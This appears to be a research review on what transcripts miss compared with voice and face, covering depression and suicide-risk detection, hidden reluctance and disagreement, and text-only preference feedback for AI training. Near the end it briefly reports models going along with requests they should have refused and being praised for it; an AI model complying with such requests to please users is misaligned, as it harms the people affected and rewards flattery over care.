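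Timing may be the most useful information that a transcript leaves out. *Can Conversational Temporal Dynamics Improve Depression Detection in Dyads?* (2026) combined three predictions of depression for 180 DAIC-WOZ interviews, based on the sound of the voice, the words and the timing of the conversation. The best weights on the development data were 0 for the sound, 0.3 for the words and 0.7 for the timing, though the exact weights mean little with so few interviews. A developer could keep timing information without keeping any audio by storing when each person started and stopped speaking.

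### Why the scores can mislead

A test on 56 people is too small to show whether a difference of a few points is real. When Tang and colleagues used their full model to screen for depression, it ranked a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one 89 percent of the time in the test group, but only 76 percent in the development group. The two groups are the same size and come from the same collection, yet this 13-point gap is much larger than most claimed gains from voice or face.

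Ishikawa and Duke (2026), in *A Multi-Probe Audit of Clinical-Interview Depression Detection Benchmarks*, trained 96 versions of a model on E-DAIC. The version that did best in repeated tests on the 219 people outside the official test group ranked twentieth on the official test, and the version that won the official test had ranked forty-first in the repeated tests. When they repeatedly drew new samples from the official test group, the winner stayed first only 32 percent of the time.

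Models may also use cues unrelated to how a person sounds or looks. Many programs pad short interviews with zeros to make all inputs the same length, and a model with access to the padding can infer how long the interview was. In Tang and colleagues' test, predictions based only on the number of times a participant spoke reached an agreement of 0.14, and voice-only and face-only models with access to the padding reached about 0.2. When the researchers hid the padding, the models' apparent skill disappeared. Interview length may therefore explain part of the success in some earlier reports of detecting depression from voice.

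Interviewers' questions are another source of inflated scores. Watawana and colleagues trained some models only on what participants said and others only on what the interviewer said. Besides the two American collections, they used ANDROIDS, a set of Italian interviews with 116 people, 64 of whom clinicians had diagnosed with depression. These are the scores of one of their models, a language model that can read long documents, averaged over the depressed and non-depressed groups:

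| | Participant's words only | Interviewer's words only |
|---|---|---|
| ANDROIDS | 0.79 | 0.98 |
| DAIC-WOZ, development | 0.71 | 0.73 |
| DAIC-WOZ, test | 0.68 | 0.53 |
| E-DAIC, development | 0.67 | 0.65 |
| E-DAIC, test | 0.40 | 0.56 |

A model can recognise depression without seeing a word from the participant, because the interviewer reacts to the participant's answers. For example, the interviewer, Ellie, asks "Do you feel therapy is useful?" mainly when someone is still in therapy, so the question reveals the previous answer. Burdisso and colleagues (2024), in *DAIC-WOZ*, had already reported this shortcut for the original collection.

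Tang and colleagues removed the interviewer's turns, which takes away the most direct version of the shortcut, but the answers can still repeat parts of the questions. One E-DAIC participant answered Ellie with "therapy is useful", which repeats most of her question.

Even without shortcuts, text models do well on these interviews partly because Ellie asks about symptoms. Ishikawa and Duke compared passages in which the same people did and did not talk about signs of depression. The text model's estimated probability of depression was 0.42 higher for the symptom passages, while the voice model's estimate hardly changed. What people say about their symptoms is legitimate evidence, but a user who asks a chatbot to fix a spreadsheet may never mention any, and then the excellent results for text don't apply.

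So far there is only patchy evidence that the voice helps in those conversations, even though it doesn't depend on the topic. Ishikawa and Duke took a voice model trained on the Italian interviews and tested it on other collections without retraining. It ranked a depressed person above a non-depressed one 77 percent of the time in a Chinese collection of 78 people, but only 52 percent of the time on E-DAIC, barely better than guessing.

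### Suicide risk on the telephone

A crisis line is a better place to look for distress in the voice, because callers are often distressed during the call. *Speech-based Psychological Crisis Assessment using LLMs* (Chiba, Luo and colleagues, 2026) used 154 real calls to a Chinese hotline, about 100 hours in all. Two senior experts had sorted the calls into no crisis, low crisis, and medium to high crisis.

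Their system uses a speech model to add notes on what it hears to the transcript of each call. In one example, the plain transcript has only "I was forced to move out of the school dorm", and the enriched one adds that the caller's voice is trembling and that they are sobbing. A language model then reads the enriched transcript and chooses one of the three levels. The language model's F1 score was 0.802 with the notes and 0.761 without them. A classifier that used only measurements of the caller's voice scored 0.471.

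The notes raised accuracy by about 6 calls out of 154. Scores varied by more than that between parts of the data, so the gain may be smaller or larger in other calls. It is still the clearest sign in these studies that the voice adds something to the words, and the notes supply that missing cue as text. A speech model that the researchers trained to judge the recordings directly reached only 0.551, although the recordings contained both the words and the voice.

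Ma, El Hachem and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Suicide Risk in Arabic Crisis Helpline Calls*, show that transcripts can reveal high suicide risk without any notes about the voice. They analysed 383 calls to Lebanon's national suicide prevention line. To protect callers, the helpline withheld the recordings and gave the researchers only transcripts without names. Their best model found 16 of the 18 high-risk calls in the test set, where "high-risk" meant that the caller had a method, some intention to act or a plan. It was less accurate at recognising a wish to be dead or vague thoughts of suicide.

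The operators in these calls ask about suicide and record the answers on the Columbia scale. The model is judged against those records, so it can succeed by finding the same answers in the transcript. This is useful to a busy helpline, but it doesn't show that the model can recognise a caller who gives the operator false answers.

Chen, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Learning and Large Language Models for Audio and Text Analysis*, used what happened later as their standard. They studied callers to a Beijing hotline whom operators had phoned again over the following months to ask about suicide attempts. Of the 46 callers in the test set, 20 had gone on to suicidal behaviour. One approach had language models summarise and judge the transcript, and another trained networks on the audio. The table also includes the 12-factor questionnaire that operators complete during a call:

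| | F1 score |
|---|---|
| Transcript | 75 |
| Audio, best model | 69 |
| Operator's questionnaire | 49 |
| Transcript and questionnaire | 76 |

The questionnaire scored below 61, the score from flagging every caller. The transcript model caught 18 of the 20 callers it should have flagged and raised 10 false alarms. The best audio model caught 17 and raised 12. Their error totals differ by three callers, which is far too few to show that either channel is better.

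The audio result, too, may partly reflect what callers said rather than how they sounded, because the networks used features produced by Whisper, a speech recognition system.

Su, Jiang and colleagues (2025) isolated the voice more fully in *Acoustic Features for Identifying Suicide Risk in Crisis Hotline Callers*, using 273 short clips from 164 calls to another Chinese hotline. A model using 50 basic measurements, such as pitch and loudness, identified the caller's risk level correctly 49 percent of the time, no better than chance. When the researchers instead used the 50 most informative of 6,373 more elaborate measurements, accuracy rose to 75 percent.

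The clips came from moments when callers were talking about suicide, in calls where two raters had agreed on the risk. Adolescents aged 12 to 18 supplied 43 percent of the high-risk clips, compared with 26 percent of the low-risk clips, and the share of male callers was also higher in the high-risk clips. Since a voice reveals age and sex, the model may have learned partly to detect those traits instead of desperation.

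Su and colleagues criticise an Australian study of 281 calls, Iyer, Nedeljkovic and Meyer's *Using Voice Biomarkers to Classify Suicide Risk in Adult Telehealth Callers* (2022). The study cut the calls into 40-millisecond pieces, treated the pieces as independent, and had no separate test set. Thousands of pieces from one call share the same speaker and telephone line, so a model can look accurate by recognising the call rather than the suicide risk.

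### What people type in a crisis

Some crisis services work entirely by text and still identify people in immediate danger. *Text Psychometrics* describes how counsellors at Crisis Text Line, an American service, ask in turn about suicidal thoughts, a plan, access to the means, and whether the person might act within 48 hours. If the danger seems high, a supervisor decides whether to contact the emergency services. In one test set of 2,358 conversations with suicidal people, 206 had led to such an intervention.

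All 206 must have typed enough for a stranger to act on. The counsellors could not hear them but could ask direct questions, which the sarcasm and emotion experiments did not allow. The other 2,152 people in the test set had expressed a desire to die but no plan, means or time frame. The researchers left out the cases in between, which made the two groups easier to tell apart than they would be in an ordinary queue of messages.

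The 206 cases don't show how many people in equal danger typed something milder and went unnoticed. Chen, Li and colleagues describe the same problem on the telephone. A 13-year-old caller talked about pressure, anxiety and disappointment with life but did not mention suicidal intent. The operator, who heard the caller's voice throughout, and the model both judged the risk low or moderate, and the follow-up showed that both were wrong.

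### How often do people deny it?

Researchers can't easily count people who hide suicidal thoughts, because a false "no" looks just like an honest one, but they can ask again in a different way. In *Single-Item Measurement of Suicidal Behaviors*, 332 of 1,570 participants said they had never seriously thought about killing themselves. When these 332 then saw a list of more specific thoughts, 3.3 percent chose "I should kill myself" and another 10.5 percent chose "maybe I should kill myself". Some may have been hiding something at first. Others may have had the thought but not considered it serious, in which case the problem was the wording of the first question.

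Hospitals can also compare a patient's answers over time. *Pediatric Suicide Attempt Non-Disclosure* searched more than 23,000 visits to a children's hospital and found 74 instances in which a patient who had once reported a suicide attempt later denied it. This happened more often when the patient came in for a medical problem than for a psychological one. Dividing 74 by 23,000 would not give a rate of concealment, because most of those patients had no attempt to deny and the count misses anyone who denied an attempt every time.

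Medical records from before a suicide also leave the question open. According to *Documentation of suicidality in connection with specialised healthcare for physical conditions*, only 24 percent of the Swedish patients studied had any note of suicidal thoughts or behaviour from specialist care for physical illness in their last two years. Nobody had assessed suicide risk in many of the others, so the lack of a note does not mean they denied having suicidal thoughts.

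These figures show that people give different answers depending on what they are asked and where, so a single "no" in a transcript is weak reassurance. None of the figures measures the share of people at risk who deny it when asked.

A good test of whether the voice reveals suicidal thoughts that people hide would record people who deny having them, wait, and compare the voices of those who later make an attempt with those who do not. The voice studies here don't do this. Su and colleagues chose clips in which callers were discussing suicide. The Australian study counted callers as at imminent risk only if they said they had the intention, a plan and the means, so callers who hid any of these could not be in the high-risk group.

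Comparing each person's voice with their own voice at other times could help, because some people always sound flat. *Acoustic Analysis of Speech for Screening for Suicide Risk* collected 348 recordings from 104 patients with mood disorders over a year, and looked for changes in each patient's voice that accompanied worsening suicidality. But it measured suicidality with rating scales, which again depend on what patients are willing to report.

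There is no good evidence that voice or face gives a usable warning when someone conceals suicidal thoughts. People are poor at detecting lies through any channel, which is a reason not to assume that voice or face gives such a warning.

### What people admit to a machine

People can be more open when the other person is removed from the conversation. A 1996 meta-analysis by Weisband and Kiesler found that people disclose more personal information on computer questionnaires than by traditional methods, especially about illegal, unethical or stigmatised behaviour. *It's Only a Computer* (2014), by Gratch, Lucas and colleagues, reviews this and related work, including a 1973 study in which people gave more honest answers about suicidal thoughts to a computer than in a traditional assessment. In another study, pairs who talked through computers in separate rooms disclosed more than pairs who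 met face to face.

These comparisons change several things at once. Someone at a computer types or clicks, is alone in the room, and may believe that nobody will read the answers soon. Gratch and colleagues, whose group also built the DAIC interviews, tried to isolate the effect of that belief. All their participants spoke with an animated interviewer. The researchers told some that a computer controlled it, and others that a person in another room controlled it and could see and hear them. After exclusions, 154 people remained.

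Participants who believed they were talking to a computer reported less fear of negative judgement (16.5 against 18.6 points) and tried less to make a good impression (56.3 against 59.8). Whether a person was really controlling the interviewer made no difference to either score. Gratch and colleagues did not measure how much people disclosed in this study, but Lucas and colleagues did in a related 2014 study. They found that people were more honest about their symptoms when they thought no human was observing, according to USC Today, the university's news site.

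Both groups in these experiments spoke aloud, so writing did not cause the difference. Lucas, Rizzo and colleagues (2017), in *Reporting Mental Health Symptoms*, even found that soldiers reported more symptoms aloud than on forms. They asked 24 American soldiers back from Afghanistan about three symptoms of post-traumatic stress. The soldiers reported an average of 0.25 symptoms on the official army form, 0.33 on an anonymous computer form, and 0.79 aloud to an animated interviewer who chatted with them first.

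The interviewer's questions were more inviting than the form's, which may explain part of the gap. In a second study, with 126 soldiers and veterans, the researchers used the same wording for both. The averages were 1.21 aloud and 1.05 on the anonymous form, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.08). The difference was clearer among people with milder symptoms, who averaged 0.53 aloud and 0.17 on the form. Everyone filled in the anonymous form first, and coders decided which spoken answers counted as symptoms. For example, they counted a soldier's remark about leaving early to avoid certain people, though the soldier might not have ticked that symptom on a form.

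A tick-box form also differs greatly from a typed conversation, in which the other side can show sympathy and ask what happened. Gratch and colleagues mention one study that compared a text system with an animated figure over repeated conversations. Over time, patients who talked with the figure gave more answers that made them look good, while those who used text gave fewer. If that pattern is general, the advantage of text may appear only after a few conversations, and most experiments are too short to detect it.

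### Lost cues against extra admissions

Whether text finds more people in distress than speech depends on how these effects combine. Suppose a share *a* of people at risk would admit it in a spoken conversation, and the voice would reveal a share *v* of the rest. Speech then identifies

*a* + (1 − *a*)*v*

of them. Text identifies the share who admit it in writing, *b*. If half would admit it aloud and the voice would reveal a fifth of the others, speech finds 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2, or 60 percent. Text does better only if more than 60 percent admit it in writing.

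These numbers are invented, and nobody has measured all three quantities in the same people, so the evidence doesn't show which effect is larger. Many studies have found the extra admissions, most strongly for stigmatised subjects, but there is hardly any direct evidence for *v*. The small gain from the voice in the crisis calls came from callers who were mostly willing to talk, so it can't be used as an estimate of *v*.

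Much of the gain in honesty seems to come from the belief that nobody is judging, which people can hold whether they type or speak. In principle, a spoken conversation with an AI could keep people open while also capturing their voice. But users may become less open if they learn that a person will listen to the recording or read the transcript. One participant in a study by Gratch and colleagues, who had heard that there were people in the next room, complained afterwards, "I would have said a lot more stuff if they weren't there."

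## What happens to disagreement when it is written down?

People hold back disagreement as well as distress, usually out of politeness. A transcript keeps an objection that someone puts into words, but it captures the reluctance behind a "yes" much less reliably, because that reluctance may show only in a pause or a flat voice. People also think less of an opponent's mind when they read an argument than when they hear it, even though they recognize the disagreement in both cases.

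### Late and wrapped in politeness

Conversation analysts, who study recordings of everyday talk, call accepting an invitation a "preferred" response and refusing it a "dispreferred" one. The terms describe social convention, not what the speaker wants, so someone who would rather stay home still gives a dispreferred response by refusing to go out. *Multimodal Assemblies for Prefacing a Dispreferred Response* lists the usual signs of a dispreferred response: a delay, an "uhm" or a breath, hedging, and an opening word such as "well" in English or "ben" in French.

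*The Timing and Construction of Preference* (Kendrick and Torreira, 2015) gives two examples from one phone call. Before Rose has finished suggesting that Bea come and see her sometime, Bea says she would like to. When Rose invites her for coffee that same morning, Bea declines without ever saying no. She says "Well that's awfully sweet of you", doesn't think she can make it, and explains that she is running an advertisement and has to stay near the phone.

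Kendrick and Torreira timed 195 replies to invitations, offers, requests and suggestions. Acceptances and refusals both most often began about a quarter of a second after the other person stopped talking, although earlier work had led the researchers to expect that refusals would regularly come later. But the first word came after more than 700 milliseconds in 25 percent of refusals, compared with 9 percent of acceptances. Kendrick and Torreira also cite a study by Stivers and colleagues (2009) of 219 yes-or-no questions, in which confirming answers came after about 75 milliseconds on average and disconfirming ones after about 400. A few very slow answers could produce such a gap between averages.

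Kendrick and Torreira's percentages imply that 29 replies began after more than 700 milliseconds. Of these, 18 were refusals, 9 were acceptances with some reservation, and 2 were plain acceptances. A long pause is therefore a good sign of reluctance but a weaker sign of refusal.

The word "well" at the start of a reply is a better sign of refusal than a pause of more than 700 milliseconds. Of the 27 replies that began with "well", 21 were refusals. Based on these counts, "well" removes about 0.08 of the 0.95 bits of uncertainty about whether a reply is a refusal, and the pause removes about 0.03. A word-for-word transcript keeps the "well", and the rest of the reply usually makes a refusal clear anyway.

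The pause before an answer is more useful when the answer is yes. Of the 11 acceptances that came after more than 700 milliseconds, 9 had some reservation, compared with 27 of the 112 that came sooner.

### "Sure, that works"

Listeners notice such pauses. In an experiment that Kendrick and Torreira describe, Roberts, Francis and Morgan (2006) played simulated phone calls in which one friend asks another for a ride and the other says "Sure!" after a gap of 0, 600 or 1,200 milliseconds. The longer the gap, the less willing the friend seemed to listeners. *Never Say No … How the Brain Interprets the Pregnant Pause in Conversation* found a similar effect in recordings of brain activity. After a 300-millisecond gap, listeners expected a "yes" more than a "no", but after a one-second gap this difference disappeared.

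Suppose a manager asks a colleague to move a meeting to Friday at five, and the colleague says "Sure, that works." Here are two invented versions of the exchange:

| | Willing | Reluctant | In a plain transcript? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gap before the answer | 0.2 seconds | 0.9 seconds | No |
| Sound before the first word | None | A breath | No |
| Words | "Sure, that works" | "Sure, that works" | Yes |
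| Pitch | Lively | Low and flat | No |
| Manager's next remark | "Great, see you then" | "Or is that too late for you?" | Yes |

The colleague's own line is identical in both transcripts. Only the manager's next remark shows that something was wrong.

In one of Kendrick and Torreira's recordings, Margy wants help with some bookkeeping, and Emma offers to come after her soup and salad. Margy waits a full second, says "well", pauses again, and then says "okay" in a low, flat voice. Emma immediately asks whether it has to be done now. A reader without the recording can tell from Emma's question that the "okay" was not wholehearted. A chatbot in Emma's place that received only the words might not have asked, and the transcript would then lack that clue too.

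A transcript can include a silence if someone thinks it worth noting. *Never Say No* describes how a Toronto councillor asked Mayor Rob Ford in 2013 whether he had bought illegal drugs in the past two years. Ford took eight seconds to say yes, and news reports covered the silence as much as the answer.

People can miss reluctance even when they hear the speaker's voice. In *GP-delivered brief weight loss interventions*, British family doctors offered patients a free referral to a weight-loss programme. Of the 16 patients who answered only "yes", 8 went and 8 did not. The doctors often took such short answers to mean that the patient welcomed the offer, even though they were in the room and could hear the tone. Some of the patients who didn't go may have meant their "yes" and changed their minds later.

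### Teaching computers to find disagreement

Researchers have tried for more than twenty years to detect agreement and disagreement in recorded meetings, originally to write better summaries. In *Detection Of Agreement vs. Disagreement In Meetings*, Hillard, Ostendorf and Shriberg (2003) combined words and prosody. Their system found nearly 80 percent of the agreeing and disagreeing remarks and confused the two only 3 percent of the time, even though the automatic transcripts got more than 45 percent of the words wrong. A year later, in *Identifying Agreement and Disagreement in Conversational Speech*, Galley and colleagues added information about who was replying to whom and whether people had agreed earlier. They reached 86.9 percent accuracy, which was 4.9 percent better than previous work.

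Accuracy overstates how well a system detects disagreement here because disagreement is rare. It made up about 6 percent of the remarks in these meetings, so a system could miss every disagreement and still be right 94 percent of the time. Germesin and Wilson (2009), in *Agreement Detection in Multiparty Conversation*, reported an accuracy of 98.1 percent on a different set of meetings, but 96 percent of the remarks there were neither agreement nor disagreement. Their system scored 0.4 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

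Germesin and Wilson also found that no phrase reliably marks disagreement. "That's right" was 2.5 times as common in agreements as elsewhere. The best phrase for disagreement, "no no", was less than half as common in disagreements as elsewhere, so they used no disagreement phrases. Their data also counted grudging concessions as agreement, so even a perfect system would not have separated a willing "yes" from a reluctant one.

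Germesin and Wilson's system relied mainly on words and on hand-made labels for the purpose of each remark, such as making a suggestion. Prosody helped more in *Can Prosody Aid the Automatic Classification of Dialog Acts in Conversational Speech?*, which included the narrower task of telling real agreement ("that's exactly right") from noises that only show someone is listening ("uh-huh"). Accuracy was 68.6 percent with words alone, 68.8 percent with prosody alone, and 76.9 percent with both. On a second set of recordings, prosody raised accuracy from 81.0 to 84.7 percent. The agreements tended to be longer and louder than the listening noises.

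In *Inter-Stance*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) surveyed people's opinions and then had 45 pairs discuss one topic they agreed on, one they disagreed on and one they felt neutral about. A text model correctly identified which kind of conversation a sentence came from 63.5 percent of the time, compared with about 33 percent by chance, but it often confused agreement with disagreement. A video model was right 85.6 percent of the time, which suggests that nods, head shakes and expressions convey far more than words.

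However, the video model's accuracy fell to 48.0 percent on people it had not seen in training. Zhang and colleagues conclude that people show agreement and disagreement in very personal ways. The model's higher accuracy on people it had seen may also come from recognising particular conversations. The text result is hard to interpret too, because every sentence took the label of its whole conversation. "What do you mean?" would count as disagreement if the pair disagreed about the topic. Disagreeing voices were somewhat higher and louder, but they overlapped too much with agreeing voices for pitch and loudness alone to identify disagreement.

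These averages mostly come from conversations in which people had no special reason to hide their opinion. *When Text Misleads* (2026) tested language models on spoken dialogues in which the voice contradicts the words, as it does in a reluctant "sure". Models that had only the transcript did well when words and voice agreed and much worse when they didn't.

### Disagreements that nobody notices

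Some disagreements can't be heard in people's voices either, because the people involved think they agree. In an example from *Illusion of Alignment* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2026), a technical lead tells an engineer to "go learn Torch". The engineer agrees and studies PyTorch, but the lead meant an older program with a similar name.

One way to find disagreements that a meeting left undiscussed is to have a model read the transcript and write multiple-choice questions about what the participants decided. Each participant answers alone, and if their answers differ, they say whether the question exposed a real disagreement that they had not discussed. In 18 real meetings with 43 participants, questions from the best of three models exposed an average of 2.89 such disagreements per meeting. The three models together found 87, or nearly 5 per meeting, and there may have been more that their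 questions missed.

Liu and colleagues used models to write 300 test dialogues containing hidden disagreements. The best general-purpose model they tried had an F1 score of 32.2 when it listed the disagreements it suspected, and 49.5 when it wrote questions for simulated participants to answer. Its score rose to 82.0 when it also received each participant's private goals and assumptions. The missing information was private, so a recording of the meeting would probably not have supplied much of it.

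### How an opponent comes across

When people do state their disagreement openly, text still changes how others see them. Schroeder, Kardas and Epley (2017), in *The Humanizing Voice*, recorded people explaining their views on divisive subjects. The first experiment covered abortion, the war in Afghanistan, and country and rap music. The others covered the candidates in the 2016 American presidential election. Other people then watched, heard or read one of these explanations and rated the speaker on traits such as being rational, logical and refined, from −3 (much less than the average person) to 3 (much more). The averages among people who disagreed with the speaker or were neutral were:

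| | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 | Experiment 3 | Experiment 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video with sound | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.70 | |
| Sound only | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.45 | 0.66 |
| Transcript read by a machine voice | | | | 0.49 |
| Transcript | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.07 | 0.28 |
| Typed statement | | 0.30 | 0.15 | |

People who heard an opponent rated the opponent's mind about 0.4 to 0.6 points higher than people who read a transcript of the same speech. Seeing the speaker as well made no significant difference. In the second experiment, listeners also found an opponent slightly more persuasive than readers did (2.49 against 2.10 on a scale from 0 to 6). Hearing the speaker had a less consistent effect on people who already agreed with them.

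Typed statements did no better than transcripts, within the margin of error. Writers can convey liking without their voices, but these writers seemed less thoughtful in writing than they did when heard speaking. The transcripts left out most filler words such as "um", so readers' irritation at those words can't explain the low ratings.

The human voice's advantage over the machine voice seemed to come partly from its varied pitch and pauses, though Schroeder and colleagues couldn't separate their effects. A pause mid-argument may suggest that someone is thinking, while one before "sure" suggests reluctance.

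The speakers in these experiments said which side they were on, and readers could see that as easily as listeners could, so the experiments don't show that readers overlook disagreement. If the effect carries over to people who review complaints about an AI, they would notice a complaint in a chat log but might think the person who made it less reasonable than if they had heard it by phone.

### Is disagreement more open in writing?

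People may also disagree more openly when they write. Germesin and Wilson's data on meetings contain 636 instances of agreement and only 70 of disagreement. *Improving Agreement and Disagreement Identification in Online Discussions* (2016), however, found much more disagreement than agreement in written online discussions.

The comparison is weak evidence about the effect of writing itself, because the people and their purposes differ too. Germesin and Wilson's participants were strangers playing roles in a team that had to design a remote control, so they had good reason to be polite. People often join online discussions to argue. The 2016 paper attributes the amount of disagreement to the function of the discussions and the relationship between the participants.

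There are still reasons to expect writing to affect how people express disagreement. A writer can't show reluctance through a pause or a flat "okay", so anyone who wants the other person to notice it has to spell it out, as in "I can do Friday, but Thursday would be easier." Objections, like negative emotions, may also be easier to write than to say. But a writer who would rather avoid the subject can type "sure", as a dissatisfied chatbot user might type "thanks" and leave, without expressing any hesitation that could be recorded.

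Liu and colleagues' method could help settle the question. If some groups discussed a decision by talking and others discussed the same decision by typing, private questions afterwards would show which groups had left more disagreements unexpressed.

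## What does text-only feedback miss about what people prefer?

A preference label can convey even less reluctance than a typed "sure". Developers could recover much of the missing information through text, by asking raters how strongly they prefer an answer and why, or by reading what users type next. Facial expressions, eye movements and mouse movements also contain some information about people's preferences, but the gains from using it have so far been small or hard to interpret.

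### At most one bit

A choice between two answers carries at most one bit of information, and less when raters disagree, because the developer can't tell whether a rater chose the answer that most people would prefer. Raters often disagree. Broukhim and colleagues cite earlier work in which raters agreed on 73 to 77 percent of comparisons between summaries and 63 percent of comparisons between chatbot answers judged for helpfulness and harmlessness.

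Suppose that raters share an underlying preference in every comparison, that each of them picks the preferred answer with the same probability *a*, and that they make mistakes independently. Two raters then agree when both are right or both are wrong:

a² + (1 − a)² = 0.73

This gives *a* = 0.839, so each rater is right about 84 percent of the time. If either answer is equally likely to be the preferred one, a label carries

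1 + 0.839 log₂ 0.839 + 0.161 log₂ 0.161 = 0.36 bits.

| Two raters agree | Each rater is right | Information per label |
|---|---|---|
| 77% | 87% | 0.44 bits |
| 73% | 84% | 0.36 bits |
| 63% | 75% | 0.20 bits |

These figures depend heavily on the assumptions. If some comparisons are easier than others, 73 percent agreement could also mean that everyone agrees on 46 percent of the pairs and chooses at random on the rest. The labels would then carry 0.46 bits on average, provided the developer knew which pairs were easy. Raters may also share a bias, such as favoring the longer answer. They would then agree even when both are wrong, and the table would overstate how much their labels reveal.

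Raters may not share a preference. If one wants a short answer and another wants detail, both labels can be accurate about what each rater prefers. The developer loses that information by pooling the labels and treating the difference as error.

### Strength, reasons and doubt

Raters can report more than their choice, such as how sure they are, without anyone recording their voice or face. As an invented example, suppose raters feel sure about half of their choices, and are right 95 percent of the time when they feel sure and 73 percent when they don't, or 84 percent overall. If they also mark whether they are sure, which takes one more click, the average label carries about 0.44 bits of information, roughly a fifth more than the choice alone.

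Cho, Jedema and colleagues (2024), in *Speechworthy Instruction-tuned Language Models*, asked raters for more than a choice between two answers. Raters also marked the chosen answer as negligibly, slightly, clearly or significantly better, and briefly explained why. Four strengths for each of two answers make eight possible labels, which can carry up to three bits.

A rater's explanation can contain far more than a label, because it isn't limited to a fixed set of options. Two raters may reject the same answer, one because a date is wrong and the other because the tone is cold. Their labels are identical, but the developer would need to fix different things.

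Raters sometimes have no preference. On 30 of Broukhim and colleagues' prompts, raters called 36 percent of the comparisons a tie when they read the answers and 34 percent when they heard them. A form without a "tie" button would have recorded all of these as preferences.

### The same answers, read or heard

Broukhim and colleagues tested whether people prefer the same answers when they hear them as when they read them. They took 100 prompts from a collection of real conversations between people and chatbots, each with two answers, and had a speech synthesiser read the answers aloud. Forty-eight raters read the answers and 46 listened to them, but all 94 read the earlier conversation as text. Raters scored each answer from 1 to 100 on a slider that hid the number, chose a winner or a tie, and could explain their choice.

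About nine people rated each answer in each form, written and spoken. Going by average ratings, readers and listeners preferred the same answer for 53 of the 100 prompts, about as many as chance would produce.

Some of the reversals make sense. When a user asked for "an interesting fact about fishes", readers preferred an answer with three facts to an answer with one, by 82 points to 48, while listeners preferred the single fact by 91 to 58. In another case, an answer recommended something to watch and then continued into an invented dialogue. Readers hardly minded the dialogue because they could skip it, but listeners had to sit through it and rated that answer more than 40 points below the alternative.

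Readers and listeners both rated longer answers higher, but the effect was about 40 percent stronger among readers. Listeners can't skim, so longer answers take them more time. They spent 136 seconds on each comparison, and readers spent 79.

Single ratings were unreliable in both groups. On a scale from 0 (only noise) to 1 (no noise), the reliability of one person's rating was 0.24 for text and 0.31 for audio. Averaging the ratings of nine people raised it to 0.74 for text and 0.81 for audio. Researchers usually call 0.75 or more "good", which takes about nine raters to reach. Many preference datasets rely on far fewer.

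### How much of the disagreement is noise?

Two panels with exactly the same preferences would sometimes disagree, especially when the answers are about equally good, so the disagreement between readers and listeners doesn't show that listening reverses nearly half of people's preferences. Broukhim and colleagues found that readers and listeners agreed more often when both groups clearly preferred one answer.

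If listening had changed nothing, we estimate that the panels would have picked the same winner about 78 percent of the time. This assumes that the difference between two answers' ratings is as reliable as the ratings themselves, and that the differences follow a bell curve. The estimate is probably too high, because two answers to the same prompt are often similar in quality, which makes the difference between them harder to measure.

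A more direct check suggests a lower figure. For 30 of the prompts, Broukhim and colleagues repeatedly split each panel into random halves and compared which answer won in each half. The halves agreed only 54 percent of the time for the reading panel and 56 percent for the listening panel. Full panels are less noisy than halves, so the reading and listening panels should agree on about 59 percent of such prompts even if the form of the answer makes no difference. The ratings for these 30 prompts were noisier than average, so the figure for all 100 prompts is probably higher.

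By this estimate, noise and close calls would produce between 22 and 41 of the 47 disagreements. With only 100 prompts, the 53 percent has a margin of error of about 10 points either way, a range that includes the lower estimate of 59 percent but not the higher one of 78.

Listening seems to change some preferences. A statistical model fitted the ratings significantly better when it let the effect of listening differ between prompts. The panels also picked different winners for 68 percent of the 40 prompts that made sense only with the earlier conversation, compared with 35 percent of the others. Noise alone would not raise disagreement above 50 percent, but with only 40 prompts, the 68 percent figure could be partly luck.

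A developer can predict to some extent which comparisons will be close. Broukhim and colleagues also had AI models rate the answers. A single human rating matched the whole panel's winner 78 percent of the time when the AI ratings of two written answers differed most, and 49 percent of the time, no better than chance, when they differed least. Across all the written comparisons, the match rate was 61 percent, which corresponds to only 0.035 bits per rating, a tenth of the estimate for summaries. Sorting the comparisons into five groups by the AI ratings nearly doubles the average, to about 0.066 bits, because the developer then knows which human ratings are more reliable.

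The experiment is relevant when a company trains a voice assistant on the preferences of people who only read its answers. But it can't show how much a developer would learn from hearing or seeing the raters, because both groups gave their feedback with the same sliders, buttons and text box, and nobody recorded their voices or faces.

Cho and colleagues found signs of this problem in 2024. People rated GPT-4's answers to 80 prompts, either as text or as synthetic speech, and each spoken answer had three raters. Listeners found the answers as relevant, helpful and correct as readers did, but gave lower scores for length (1.44 against 1.70 out of 2), amount of information and ease of understanding. Nearly all the complaints about length were that the answer was too long. The researchers then collected about 20,000 preferences from people who only listened. They used these preferences, along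 with instructions based on advice for radio writers, to adapt two models. The adapted models did at least as well as the originals in about three quarters of comparisons.

### What users type next

Users rarely press chatbots' feedback buttons. *Scalable User Feedback via Implicit Sentiment in Developer Prompts* (2025) followed 372 users of a programming assistant for nine weeks. They pressed thumbs up or thumbs down for 0.6 percent of messages, in about 2 percent of conversations. But 67 percent of the conversations continued after the assistant's first answer, so the users' next messages could show their opinion of it.

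Users' follow-up messages often contain feedback. "Could you label y-axis in this plot?" is a request, but it also shows that the first plot wasn't quite what the user wanted. In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) labelled every user message after the opening one in 108 conversations. In 34 everyday conversations chosen at random, 30 of the users' second messages contained feedback. Most of it was negative, with users rephrasing the request, pointing out or correcting a mistake, or asking for something missing.

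Praise was rare, and Liu, Zhang and Choi found that some users praised a model for going along with a request it should have refused. A developer who rewarded every answer that users praised would make this behaviour more common.

Negative feedback is safer to learn from because it often includes the correction. Still, when Liu, Zhang and Choi trained a model on answers rewritten to address users' complaints, the model improved on a test with short questions but not on one with longer, more complex requests.

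The feedback may be more useful than such results suggest, because the usual judges miss its value. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) had two models revise answers that real users had complained about, sometimes showing them the complaint and sometimes not.

| | Fixed without the complaint | Fixed with the complaint |
|---|---|---|
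| Larger model | 70% | 89% |
| Smaller model | 26% | 53% |

The researchers then asked a strong AI judge which revision was better in cases where only the one based on the complaint had fixed the problem. The judge picked that revision in 34 percent of cases for the larger model and 54 percent for the smaller one. An AI judge that supplies preference labels could therefore steer training away from what the user asked for, even when the user has typed it.

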